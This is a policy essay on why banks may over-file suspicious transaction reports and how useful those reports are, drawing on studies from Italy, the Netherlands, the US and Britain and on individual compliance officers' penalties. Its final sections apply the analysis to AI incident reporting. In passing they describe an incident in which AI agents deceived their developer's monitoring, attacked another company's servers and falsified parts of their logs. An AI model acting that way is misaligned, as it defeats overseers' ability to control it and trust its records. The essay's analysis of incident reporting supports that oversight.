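A large share of false alarms does not prove that a bank is over-reporting in Takáts's sense, which means reporting transfers that the bank itself does not find suspicious. In the example, 11 of every 12 reports concern an honest transfer even when the bank reports exactly as selectively as the government would like.

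### When no fine works

No fine can produce selective reporting if any fine high enough to make the bank monitor is also high enough to make it report everything. With the prior and precision used here, this happens when monitoring costs more than about eight times as much as filing.

Poor signals have the same effect. If precision is 70% instead of 90%, the floor is 329, which is above the ceiling of 232. Better signals widen the range. At 99% precision, it runs from 204 to about 9,800. A bank that can tell launderers from honest customers misses few cases, so it can face the threat of a heavy fine without filing defensively.

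Cheap filing causes trouble too. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report from 1 to 0.1 while monitoring still costs 2. The ceiling drops to 89, while the floor barely moves, to 223. The effort of writing reports had discouraged the bank from filing too many, and without it the bank has little reason to leave anything out.

### Lower fines and a fee for each report

If the expected fine is above the ceiling, the simplest remedy is to lower the expected fine. Takáts also suggests that supervisors guarantee banks with a good reporting record a period without fines. This would reduce the pressure on those banks to report too much, and supervisors could still punish banks with a poor record.

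His other remedy is to charge the bank for each report. In the example, with the expected fine at 1,000, a fee of 1 doubles the cost of filing. This raises the ceiling from 892 to 1,784, above the expected fine, and the floor only from 234 to 246, so the bank goes back to reporting only the high signals. The argument for a fee is that each report makes all the others less valuable, and without a fee the bank filing it does not bear that loss. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group, and each bank would still have a reason to be selective. Takáts expects that governments may have to introduce or raise fees as technology makes reports cheaper.

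Charging banks for reporting looks perverse, and too high a fee would make them stop looking for suspicious activity. The government would also need to know roughly the lowest and highest fees that would work, which in practice means guessing at the prior and the precision.

The model also implies that fines on banks should be lower for more harmful crimes, which most legislators would dislike. When a crime becomes more harmful, the government investigates harder and finds more of the cases that banks did not report. That raises the expected fine even if the legislature does not change the fine itself. If the chance of discovery doubles from 10% to 20%, the range for the fine in the example falls from about 2,340–8,920 to about 1,170–4,460. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States investigated more and also raised its fines.

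### The American evidence

Takáts compared trends in fines, reports and prosecutions. Total American fines and restitution payments for laundering-related offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's own penalties for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year on average between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although the estimated amount of laundering stayed roughly level.

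FinCEN described much the same problem in April 2005. It warned that institutions were coming to see filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

All of this is consistent with the model, but it is weak evidence that fines caused the decline. Prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN levied its first penalties for neglected reports. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they would leave out a drug-dealing conviction that a report helped to secure. And prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001. A better test would compare banks that came under pressure with similar banks that did not, to separate the effect of pressure from other changes.

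### What inspections did in Italy

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison using 736 banks in Italy in 2012 and 2013. The Bank of Italy or the Italian FIU inspected 325 of them. Of the inspections, 192 led to disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine, and 77 of these actions concerned failures in reporting.

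Inspected banks averaged 22 reports a quarter before the inspection and 40 afterwards. That increase overstates the effect of inspection, because reporting was changing for other reasons and the authorities did not choose banks at random. The researchers therefore compared each inspected bank's change from the quarter before its inspection to the quarter after with the change at uninspected banks. They weighted the uninspected banks to resemble the inspected ones in size, region, transaction volume and past reporting. The estimated increase was then about 3.6 reports a quarter, or 18%.

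If the banks had been filing needless reports to avoid punishment, the additional reports should have been less useful than the earlier ones. The Italian FIU rates every report from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgement, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as high risk. Inspections added about 1.7 high-risk reports and 1.6 low-risk ones a quarter. About half of the reports had been high risk before, and that share did not change by a statistically significant amount.

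*Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, adds records of what investigators did with the reports. It finds that the increase extended to reports that mattered for investigations, and offers suggestive evidence that banks worked harder and became better at screening.

Almost all of the increase came from banks that the authorities had disciplined. Inspections that ended without action had no clear effect on the number of reports. Fear of punishment, or at least experience of it, therefore produced more reports in Italy, but the reports were not noticeably worse.

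Banks also rate their own reports, from 1 to 5. After an inspection, they filed 17% more reports that they rated high risk, but only 7% more that they rated low risk. The FIU's own ratings showed no such improvement in the mix. Gara and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that the banks may have honestly thought their new reports were more serious, or may have wanted to appear more diligent. The second possibility matters for Takáts's model. A bank that can grade its suspicion could in principle tell the FIU which reports to ignore, and extra reports would then do much less harm. But if the bank inflates its grades under pressure, the FIU learns little more than that a report exists.

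This is the best evidence on the question, but the statistical method cannot rule out hidden differences between inspected banks and the rest. The main comparison covers only one quarter after each inspection, so it does not show whether the improvement lasted. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or its FIU, the authorities whose inspections they were assessing.

### Were Italian banks crying wolf a few years earlier?

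Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues (2023), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reach a less comfortable conclusion about Italy from 2009 to 2012. The country had just moved to a risk-based approach, which required banks to judge for themselves how suspicious a transaction was instead of relying mainly on standard criteria. The researchers examined whether banks then demanded more or less evidence before reporting.

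Their theory adds deterrence to the problem. A potential launderer compares his chance of being reported if he launders money with his chance if he stays honest. If banks report only the most blatant cases, both chances are low. If banks report everyone, both are high, and honesty offers no protection. Deterrence is strongest when banks require a level of evidence in between, where the gap between the two chances is widest. That level does not generally minimise the number of errors, so a system can deter well and still produce many false alarms.

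Because nobody can observe how much evidence a bank demands before filing a report, the researchers compared the number of reports in each Italian province with the number of crimes that generate money to launder, such as drug trafficking, fraud and usury. Many reports relative to crime suggested that banks were demanding little evidence. On this measure, banks demanded less and less evidence between 2009 and 2012. The number of reports also grew faster than banking activity, and the share that the FIU dismissed rose in 2009 and 2010. The researchers infer that false alarms increased, and they suggest that one reason was that banks faced severe sanctions for missing a launderer and none for reporting too much.

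The inference is plausible but weakly supported. The measure of how much evidence banks demanded is built from the number of reports, so we would expect the two to move together. Dismissals fell again after the FIU installed a new computer system, which suggests that the dismissal rate depended partly on how quickly the FIU could work through its backlog. And as the worked example shows, most reports can be false alarms even when banks report selectively.

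The researchers also judge that deterrence in the Italian system was close to its maximum around 2010 and 2011, and they conclude that banks probably missed fewer launderers than before. But they had no data on missed cases and based that conclusion on their model alone.

### The Dutch exception

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the United States, which moved towards risk-based reporting in 1996, with the Netherlands, which did so in 2005. In the United States, reports from banks and similar institutions roughly quadrupled, from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Dutch reports, excluding those from money-transfer businesses, halved from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007.

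The Dutch reports also seemed good. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and the FIU then decides which of them are suspicious. In 2007 it classed 48% of the banks' reports as suspicious, compared with 7% of those from dealers in expensive goods such as cars and diamonds. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, and Unger and van Waarden put the Dutch conviction rate per inhabitant at about five times the American federal rate.

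They attribute the contrast largely to differences in punishment. In the years after 2001, American authorities imposed penalties of $25 million on Riggs Bank, $50 million on AmSouth and $80 million on ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank. In the Netherlands, the maximum fine for not reporting was €150,000. Prosecutors there handled about 75 cases of non-reporting a year and settled three quarters of them for between €175 and €11,250. Dutch officials also preferred advice to sanctions, and they had written the new reporting criteria with the banks' trade association.

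The comparison supports Takáts, but less strongly than it first appears to. The decline in Dutch reports exists only if money-transfer businesses, which made 88% of all reports in 2007, are left out. With them included, the total rose that year from about 173,000 to 214,000. Unger and van Waarden reasonably exclude them because two large firms, Western Union and MoneyGram, had recently come under the reporting duty and because most of their reports concerned small sums that American law would not cover. The Netherlands had also raised the amount above which banks must always report from €10,000 to €15,000, and this alone would have reduced the number of reports.

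The conviction figures are also an imperfect measure of how well Dutch banks reported. Money laundering became a separate crime in the Dutch penal code only in 2001, so convictions were likely to rise from a low base whatever the banks did. The Dutch FIU could also check each report against police, tax and company records, so it may deserve some of the credit for the banks' apparent skill at picking out suspicious customers.

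Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could simply copy the Dutch and lower its fines. They see heavy penalties as part of an American legal culture in which people sue readily, courts award large damages and officials apply rules strictly. A bank used to being punished for mistakes in every other part of its business will still over-report to be safe, even if the government cuts this one fine.

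The Dutch exception didn't last either. DNB, the Dutch central bank and bank supervisor, has since written that the number of unusual transactions reported by banks "has risen sharply" as banks worked harder to comply with the law. By 2025 the Dutch FIU was receiving more than three million reports a year from all sources, though that figure includes many credit-card transactions and isn't directly comparable with the 2007 figure.

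### Why the studies disagree

The Italian inspection study may be consistent with Takáts's model, though it is sometimes taken as a refutation. In his model, more pressure improves reporting as long as the expected fine starts below the ceiling, and many Italian banks probably started below it. In half of the quarterly figures, a bank filed two reports or fewer, which looks more like barely monitoring than reporting everything. Discipline gave such banks a reason to start looking. American banks after 2001 were already filing many reports when the fines went up, so their expected fines may have been above the ceiling.

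When Italian inspectors found a suspicious transaction that a bank had failed to report, they showed it to the bank and asked for an explanation. That frightens a bank, but it also teaches it what a missed case looks like. In the terms of the model, the inspection raised both the expected fine and the precision of the bank's signal, and a more precise signal raises the ceiling. An American bank that read about the AmSouth penalty in the newspaper had more reason to fear a fine, but didn't learn which suspicious transactions it was missing.

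Part of the disagreement is about how to measure a report's quality. An FIU's rating is quick and covers every report, but it is an early opinion. A dismissal may mean the report was worthless or the FIU was busy. A conviction is stronger evidence, but it may come years later and depends on police, prosecutors and courts. The argument about crying wolf concerns whether the bank itself found the transfer suspicious, and none of these measures shows that directly.

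The comparisons also differ in strength. Gara and colleagues compared disciplined banks with similar banks in the same country and the same months. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues followed all of Italy after a change of law, with no comparable country that had kept the old law. Unger and van Waarden compared two countries that differ in almost every way. Where the studies conflict, the inspection study by Gara and colleagues deserves the most weight, but it shows only the effect of moderate pressure on individual banks, most of which were reporting little. None of these studies tests how very large fines affect banks that already report a lot, which is the case that worried Takáts.

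### Where to expect over-reporting

The model also applies outside banking. Takáts applies it to auditors, whom regulators may punish for failing to flag a transaction that later damages a company's value. He also applies it to manufacturers, whose customers may sue over a missing warning but never over an unnecessary one. He sees the same kind of failure in terms of service, which most people have at some point confirmed reading without opening them.

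In any field, people are likely to over-report when the penalty they expect for missing a case is large compared with the effort of filing one more report. Over-reporting is more likely when the signs of a problem are weak, because even careful reporters then miss cases. It is also more likely when the recipient cannot tell a strong report from a weak one, either because the form has no place to record the difference or because everyone ticks "high risk".

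If a supervisor also judges the reporter only by how the case turned out, reporting is the safest choice. If the supervisor instead reads the reporter's notes from the time and asks whether the decision was sensible, a careful person can safely leave out a doubtful case. American banks need not document a decision not to file, which saves them paperwork, but a bank that keeps no record gives up its best defence.

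When true cases are very rare, most reports will be false alarms even if everyone reports selectively. But a missed case is then also unlikely, so rarity by itself gives people more reason to stop looking than to report everything.

Most current AI laws do not meet these conditions. Their triggers are mostly harms and events that a developer can recognise, so the signal is precise, and California's maximum penalty is small relative to a large developer's revenue. The more likely failure there is that the company doesn't look hard enough for incidents. The EU's fines create a much stronger incentive to report, but it requires reports of serious incidents, not suspicions.

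A duty to report suspicious behaviour by AI agents, with a heavy fine for missing a dangerous case, would be closer to the situation Takáts describes. An odd action is weak evidence that an agent is dangerous, and software could draft the reports almost for free. A developer would be reporting on itself, which gives it a reason not to report that a bank mostly lacks.

The same pressures affect reports made inside a firm. British bank clerks have every reason to pass anything odd to a designated officer, and the system copes because that officer filters the reports. In an AI company, monitoring software could send the officer thousands of flags a day, and only the officer would bear the burden. If the officer faces a severe penalty for dismissing a flag that mattered but none for forwarding those that didn't, the safest choice is to forward them all.

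## How useful are the reports that get filed?

Suppose the bank reports the café owner's £40,000 payment and nobody at the NCA opens a case. Anyone judging the report after a year would call it useless. Two years after the bank filed it, a detective investigating a tax fraud searches the database for the owner's name, finds the report and learns of a bank account she didn't know about. A measure of usefulness would capture this only if it counted the investigations that reports support, not just those they start, and if the detective recorded where she learned of the account.

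British figures vary widely for this reason. The Proceeds of Crime Lawyers Association told the Law Commission that businesses filed 634,113 reports between October 2015 and March 2017, and that the NCA could identify arrests in only 36 cases. The Financial Action Task Force estimated in 2018 that British reports contributed to about 7,900 money-laundering investigations and 1,400 convictions a year. The figure of 36 seems to cover only cases in which the NCA had refused consent to a transaction, while the Task Force's figures cover any case to which a report contributed.

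### What happens to a hundred reports

One way to judge the reports' usefulness is to see how many lead to further investigation. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *From suspicion to action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of reports further.

*What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) uses official statistics for 2009 to 2020 to trace what happened to Italian reports after they were filed. Italy's financial intelligence unit adds its own analysis to each report and passes it to the Economic Crime Police, who analysed about 882,000 reports in those years. The police closed almost half at a preliminary stage. Specialist units investigated many of the others and recorded 197,361 outcomes, and some reports had more than one. About 60% of these outcomes were of no interest to the judicial authorities, 24% supported an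 investigation already under way, and 4% led to new criminal proceedings.

Of the reports the police analysed, about one in 19 helped an existing investigation and about one in 100 led to new proceedings. The study gives two counts of new proceedings, 7,712 and 8,979, but the rate is roughly one in 100 with either.

Aziani and Nazzari suggest a reason reports help existing cases more often than they start new ones. A bank may report a customer because it has learned that he is already under investigation. The report may still contain something the police need, but the bank didn't discover the suspect.

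The share of useful reports also depends on which ones investigators read. In 2012 the Italian police analysed 17,245 reports, little more than a quarter of those they received that year, and judged 71% of the analysed reports relevant. In 2017 they analysed 147,436, including many left over from earlier years, and judged 19% relevant. The number of relevant reports still rose, from about 12,000 to about 28,000. The police may also have picked out the most promising reports in 2012 and left the rest for later, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the reports got worse.

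Banks see less of how their reports are used than the police do, because they can count only the investigators who contact them. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, covered 19 American banks. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept records of law enforcement inquiries, the median bank received inquiries about 4% of its reports.

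That figure leaves out reports that gave investigators what they needed, because those investigators had no reason to call the bank. Critics of the American system still often cite it as the share of reports that anyone uses. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 agencies can search its database directly, and the banks never learn about most of those searches. The institute also wants the government to change the rules, so it has an interest in a low number.

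### What happens in a hundred investigations

Suspicious activity reports look much more useful when the starting point is investigations instead of reports. The criminal investigators of the IRS, the American tax authority, publish the most detailed figures. According to their *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, almost 80% of the investigations they opened in the 2025 fiscal year had a suspicious activity report about the main subject. But only 11.7% of investigations originated from any kind of bank filing. About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report, so such reports started roughly one in ten of all investigations.

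The larger number is harder to interpret because the investigators search the database in 94% of their cases, and a report they find may contain nothing new to them. The IRS also reports a 98% conviction rate for cases with bank filings, but without the rate for cases that had none, this is weak evidence of what the filings contributed.

FinCEN gives similar figures for the FBI. In five of the bureau's programmes, the share of active investigations linked to suspicious activity reports or currency transaction reports ranged from 15% in international terrorism to 48% in organised drug crime. Banks must file currency transaction reports on cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they suspect anything. The FBI counted about 20,000 suspicious activity reports on the subjects of those investigations, or about 0.4% of the 4.8 million that institutions filed that year, although other agencies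 use the reports too. A large share of investigations can therefore benefit from reports even though most reports are no help to any investigation.

Investigators mostly like having the reports. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies. More than 72% had used bank filings in investigations between 2015 and 2018, and users most often found them helpful for identifying new subjects. In FinCEN's own survey of people who search its database, 86% of about 1,400 respondents said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that fewer than 80% of those asked replied, and that it did not check whether those who didn't reply were less satisfied.

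The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that wants to require warrants for such searches, objects that people who receive free information will always say they value it. That is a fair criticism of the headline figure, which measures satisfaction, but it is less persuasive against the IRS figures, which record how cases began.

The value of a single report is also hard to judge because investigators often use many reports together. FinCEN gives annual awards for prosecutions that made good use of bank filings. Investigators in the 37 prosecutions nominated for the 2025 fiscal year had reviewed 16,172 filings of all kinds, an average of 437 per case. Few of those filings would have meant much alone, and nobody could say how much each one contributed to a conviction. In a later review, GAO called for consistent tracking of the outcomes of American efforts against illicit finance,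 which would at least make the figures comparable from year to year.

### Do more reports bring more convictions?

If reports are useful, countries that collect more of them might convict more money launderers. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, tested this with Europol's counts of reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014. They compared the number of reports each year with the average number of convictions in the years that followed, up to three, because cases take time.

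At first they found a sub-linear power law, in which convictions rose in proportion to a power of the number of reports, with an exponent below one. If the exponent were a half, a country would need four times as many reports to double its convictions. Each additional report would still add something, but less than the one before.

They then compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as the Dutch practice of counting "unusual" transactions where others count suspicious ones. The relationship still held, even after they controlled for the size of the police force and the hidden economy. It disappeared when they allowed for changes over time that all the countries shared. Both reports and convictions had been rising across Europe, and this common trend, together with differences between countries, may explain the whole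 pattern.

Jensen and colleagues conclude that a country cannot count on more convictions just because it collects more reports, but they do not show that reports are useless. Reports could have a real effect that is too small to detect in this data. The study also measures only convictions for money laundering, which are just part of what reports produce. In Italy from 2010 to 2014, only about 10% of the new proceedings that came from reports and the FIU's own notes involved laundering charges. Almost three quarters concerned other offences, such as fraud, tax crime and loan-sharking.

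### What makes a report poor

Few outsiders have read the reports, because the law keeps them confidential. The Law Commission analysed a sample after publishing its consultation in 2018, and described this as the first independent analysis of its kind in Britain. Its researchers read 536 authorised disclosures, which ask for consent to a transaction, and 100 required disclosures, which only give information. The authorised disclosures were all those that arrived on selected days, one for each day of the working week. The British FIU picked the required disclosures at random.

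The most common fault was a missing reason for suspicion. In 15% of the authorised disclosures and 13% of the required ones, the researchers found no suspicion that met even the "more than fanciful" standard from *Da Silva*. They found reasonable grounds for suspicion in about 53% of the authorised disclosures and only 32% of the required ones. So more than half of the required disclosures expressed a suspicion without giving an objective reason. British law accepts such reports, but a detective who reads one has to work out what worried the bank.

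Other reports left out facts. FIU staff estimated that they needed more information for 12% of authorised disclosures, and they have only seven working days to decide on each one. In the year to March 2018, they closed 2,015 disclosures without a decision. Some lacked an essential fact, and the FIU couldn't reach the reporter or get the answer in writing. In other cases, the reporter had withdrawn the request or made it by mistake.

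Some reporters also repeated themselves. One customer had committed several mortgage frauds, and the reporter filed a separate disclosure for each, changing only the addresses and house values. A single report linking the properties would have been quicker to read and would have shown the pattern.

The NCA asks reporters to add codes for the kind of activity they suspect. An investigator who searches by code will miss a report with the wrong one, and in 2018 the NCA had to publish guidance on the codes that people were using incorrectly.

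Some reports were too short to include the essentials, and some longer ones buried them in irrelevant detail. The Law Commission acknowledged that it had not been able to ask investigators what they thought of the same reports. Investigators' views matter because a badly written report can still contain a telephone number that a detective needs.

### Feedback, forms and guidance

Most banks learn very little about how to improve their reports. The American Bankers Association complains that a bank typically files a report and "hears nothing more". Similarly, in Britain, two former detective superintendents and the criminologist Mike Levi told a Law Commission consultation that some reports had produced excellent results, but that the agencies using them did not tell the National Crime Agency (NCA), and the NCA did not tell the banks. They thought that before trying to cut the number of reports,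 the government should spend money on reviewing cases and explaining what had worked.

The best evidence that feedback helps comes from the Italian inspections, in which officials showed banks the suspicious transactions they had missed. But the inspections also threatened banks with punishment, so the study cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the threat.

Governments have started to offer feedback outside inspections. The UK government says its officials now regularly review the quality of reports and tell reporters and their regulators about problems. It also set up an advisory group of regulators and businesses in 2021. In the US, a partnership called CI-FIRST, announced in March 2025, gives banks feedback on their filings and alerts about current crimes, according to the IRS (2026). It is too new to have shown many results. The Egmont Group (2026), an international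 network of financial intelligence units, still lists weak feedback and defensive or poor reports among the common failings of less effective systems.

A good form can prevent some faults in reports. For required disclosures, the British form already directed reporters to identify the suspect and the property. The Law Commission recommended a new online form that would adapt to each kind of reporter and collect the facts investigators need. In the United States, the Treasury Office of Inspector General found in *The Universal Suspicious Activity Report and Electronic Filing Have Helped Data Quality* (2018) that a common form and electronic filing had improved the data, though problems remained.

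Forms can be too long. The American Bankers Association says that the current ones contain many boxes that investigators never read but that banks can get into trouble for filling in wrongly. The association lobbies for banks, which have an interest in simpler forms, but it also asks for one addition, a way to flag the reports that a bank considers most urgent. This could help investigators a great deal if banks used it sparingly, though Italy's experience with banks' own risk ratings suggests that they might not.

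Guidance helps only if people can follow it. The Law Commission found that a designated officer in a British bank might have to consult a dozen sources, which differed on what counts as suspicion. Guidance for the financial sector said a suspicion must have "some foundation", while guidance for lawyers said it need not be clearly or firmly based on specific facts. The commission proposed a single set of statutory guidance.

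Through partnerships with banks, investigators can tell them what to look for now. AUSTRAC, which is both Australia's FIU and its anti-money-laundering supervisor, asked banks to concentrate on payments linked to illegal tobacco and gave them a code to put on the reports. Adding a code like this takes almost no effort and lets an investigator find every relevant report at once. In the United States, more than 7,200 institutions have registered to share information with one another, which helps because each bank usually sees only one end of a payment. About 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in the 2025 fiscal year, a little over 1% of the total. These figures don't show whether those reports were better than others.

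### Reports written by language models

Banks have used machine learning to pick out suspicious transactions for years, and have recently begun using language models to write the reports. By late 2025, AUSTRAC officials had met several banks to urge more care in using language models this way, and had reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*. Katie Miller, a deputy chief executive of AUSTRAC, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports with a lot of data but little intelligence. She also warned that banks might file in bulk to avoid penalties.

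Miller was describing the risk of a future surge in reports. She said banks were leaning towards fewer and better reports, and that AUSTRAC would need to look into any bank that used AI simply to file more. In *More SARs, not better ones*, an article from the research arm of Thomson Reuters, Butler expects AI agents to increase American filings dramatically. Thomson Reuters sells software to compliance departments, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

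The concern is reasonable even without a count, because Takáts's model implies that lower filing costs encourage banks to report everything, and a language model removes most of the work of writing. It may also remove a useful clue. A compliance officer with only a vague worry tends to write a thin explanation, which an experienced reader will notice, but a language model can write three confident-sounding paragraphs about a weak case as easily as about a strong one.

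Banks could instead use the same software to fix several of the faults the Law Commission found. It could check that a report names the account and gives a reason, warn when the code doesn't match the description, or combine five near-identical reports into one. In these uses, the suspicion still comes from the officer. If the bank uses the model to explain why a transaction is suspicious, the model may give a reason that nobody at the bank had.

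AI developers would face this problem immediately if they had to report suspicions, because they already use models to monitor other models. A monitoring model might describe an agent's behaviour well but get an important detail wrong, so readers would need the original record to check the report.

### What a report on an AI incident leaves out

California's SB 53 does not require developers to provide that record. The table compares the four items the law does require with what Aziani and Nazzari say bank reports usually contain, though the details vary by country.

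| An investigator wants to know | Bank's suspicious activity report | SB 53 incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was involved | Names and identifiers of sender and recipient | No separate item for the model or its version |
| When it happened | Period of the transactions | Date of the incident |
| What happened | Type of transaction, amount and description of the scheme | Short, plain description |
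| Where it happened | Location of the banks and countries of the parties | Whether internal use was involved |
| Why the firm reported it | Explanation of the suspicion | Reasons the event meets the legal definition |
| What records exist | In the United States, the bank keeps them for five years and provides them on request | No logs required, and no power to demand a follow-up report |

If OpenAI had filed such a report on the Hugging Face attack, it could have completed the form by giving the dates, saying that agents had deceived its monitoring, describing an attack on another company's servers during a hacking test, and confirming that the use was internal. California would have learned that the attack took place, but not necessarily which models took part, how the agents reached the internet, or whether the irregular activity in May was connected.

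An investigator would first want logs of the instructions the agents received, the commands they ran and the messages they exchanged. A summary by the developer may be wrong, because the developer may misunderstand what happened in the first days. In the Hugging Face case, some agents falsified parts of their logs, so the investigator would also need records from systems the agents could not alter.

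Nobody outside the company can try to reproduce an incident without knowing the exact version of the model and the instructions and tools it had. Developers change their models often, and two versions with the same public name may behave differently. The same version may also behave differently with new instructions or tools.

The investigator would also need to know which safeguards were running. If an agent escaped while its monitoring was switched off for a test, the developer can keep the monitoring on next time. If the agent got past monitoring that was working as designed, other companies with similar monitoring may have the same weakness, and the authority may want to warn them.

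Bank reports are often useful because investigators can search them for a name or account number and connect it with other information. SB 53 doesn't require any comparable identifier. If two developers report that agents hid their activity in the same way, or one developer reports the same model twice, an official has to notice the connection from the descriptions. A careful official could do that by reading every report while there are few, but it would be much harder with hundreds. Adding a model identifier and a code for the type of failure would take each developer only a few minutes.

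Collecting logs and finding root causes takes time, so a developer that must report within 72 hours or 15 days may not have them ready. The EU code allows for this with later updates and a final report, while California lets the developer decide whether to add anything.

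## Does personal liability make the designated officer report better?

Takáts's model treats a bank as a single decision-maker, but in practice the designated officer often decides whether to report, while shareholders pay the bank's fines. An officer who dismisses a suspicion to avoid conflict with a colleague may lose nothing when a regulator fines the bank years later. Some governments therefore threaten to penalize the officer as well as the bank.

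### What the officer risks

A designated officer in Britain who fails to pass on a suspicion can face up to five years in prison, a fine or both, according to the Gambling Commission's guidance on failure-to-disclose offences. For officers in the regulated sector, the offence is section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, and prosecutors almost never use it. In an answer to Parliament reproduced by the British political archive UKPOL (2016), a minister counted two prosecutions under section 331 between the 2009/10 financial year and December 2014. Official figures for 2012 to 2021 also show only two new cases. Dominic Thorncroft, an officer convicted in 2021, owned the London money-services business whose suspicious payments he failed to report, so he was not an employee giving way to a boss.

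Prosecutors charge ordinary staff slightly more often. The Law Society's *Prosecution of ‘failure to disclose’ offences* reports seven section 330 cases in 2019 to 2020, not all of which ended in conviction. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, had prosecuted nobody under either section by March 2023, according to its response to a freedom of information request, *Information on Proceeds of Crime Act* (2023).

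An officer has more to fear from the FCA's own penalties. Since 2016 Britain's senior managers regime has made named executives answerable for particular parts of a bank's business. The regime prescribes 21 responsibilities, and a firm should assign each to one person so that the board can't claim nobody was responsible for a failure (Oxford Law Blogs, 2023). The money laundering reporting officer holds one of the regime's listed roles, senior management function 17 (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2025). Regulators approve senior managers before they start, and can fine or ban them later.

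In the United States, FinCEN can seek a civil penalty from an individual for a firm's failures, and a settlement can bar that person from compliance work.

### Haider, LaFontaine and Smith

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company with a network of outlets, until May 2008. In 2017 he settled a government lawsuit and admitted the facts set out in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). By March 2007 his fraud team had given him a draft policy for disciplining or closing outlets with a high risk of fraud. The sales department objected, and MoneyGram adopted no such policy while he worked there.

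The next month the fraud team recommended closing a number of outlets in Canada and sent Haider figures on 49 of them. Those 49 accounted for about 58% of reported fraud on MoneyGram transfers to Canada over six months. One man owned or operated four of them, which had drawn 150 fraud reports in that time, with losses of more than $300,000. Haider had the final say on closing outlets, but the sales department objected and he left most of the 49 open. He had also organised the work so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not see the fraud team's totals for each outlet.

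FinCEN originally assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*. He paid $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. The case was apparently FinCEN's first against an individual for mismanaging an anti-money-laundering programme, as Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) noted.

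Michael LaFontaine was chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, a more senior job than running the reporting desk. The bank used software to flag suspicious transactions, but it capped the number of alerts and had too few staff to review even those. FinCEN said that two subordinates told LaFontaine the caps made the system inadequate. A staff memo described the team as "stretched dangerously thin". The bank's federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had also warned it about such caps several times, but the bank kept them for at least five years.

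In March 2020 LaFontaine agreed to pay FinCEN $450,000. The bank's penalties from four authorities totaled $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. The Comptroller separately ordered LaFontaine to pay $50,000, and he neither admitted nor denied the order's findings, according to BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer*.

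Steven Smith had much less power than either American. In February 2011 he became the reporting and compliance officer of Sonali Bank (UK), a small Bangladeshi-owned bank. The bank's internal auditors repeatedly warned him about its controls. The FCA found that he nevertheless told the board the controls were working well, failed to report the auditors' concerns properly, and did not press senior managers hard enough for more staff. In October 2016 it fined him £17,900, after a 30% discount for settling early, and banned him from reporting and compliance roles at regulated firms. The FCA also fined the bank £3.25 million and stopped it from taking deposits from new customers for 168 days.

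The FCA accepted that Smith was overworked and had too little support from senior managers. It still held him responsible, because he could have taken his concerns to senior managers, a board committee or the auditors, set them out in his annual report, or told the FCA in confidence, but did none of these.

Each of these men lost money for tolerating a weak system after colleagues or auditors had warned him about it, not for honestly deciding, after a proper check, that a customer looked innocent. Filing more reports on doubtful customers would not have fixed the system, so the cases give officers less reason to report defensively than the wording of section 331 does.

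### How often regulators punish individuals

Most penalties still fall on firms alone. In November 2025 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined J.P. Morgan SE, the American bank's Frankfurt subsidiary, €45 million for filing suspicious activity reports late (Oppenheim, 2025, *Germany fines JPMorgan €45 million for anti-money-laundering failings*). The fine, BaFin's largest ever, fell on the company, not its reporting officer. Sims, reporting for Reuters, adds that the bank had "systematically" filed late between October 2021 and September 2022, and that it said the delays had not impeded any investigation. Britain's FCA (2025) likewise fined two Barclays companies £42 million for poor handling of financial crime risks.

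Money laundering and other financial crime was the most common theme among the FCA's fines in 2025, accounting for five of that year's 22 final notices, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson, whose count includes both firms and individuals. Senior managers were rarely investigated on any subject in March 2022, when they accounted for only 47 of the FCA's 374 open investigations into individuals, according to Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality?* Jones reported that lawyers told Reuters in 2020 they were surprised by how few sanctions the senior managers regime had produced.

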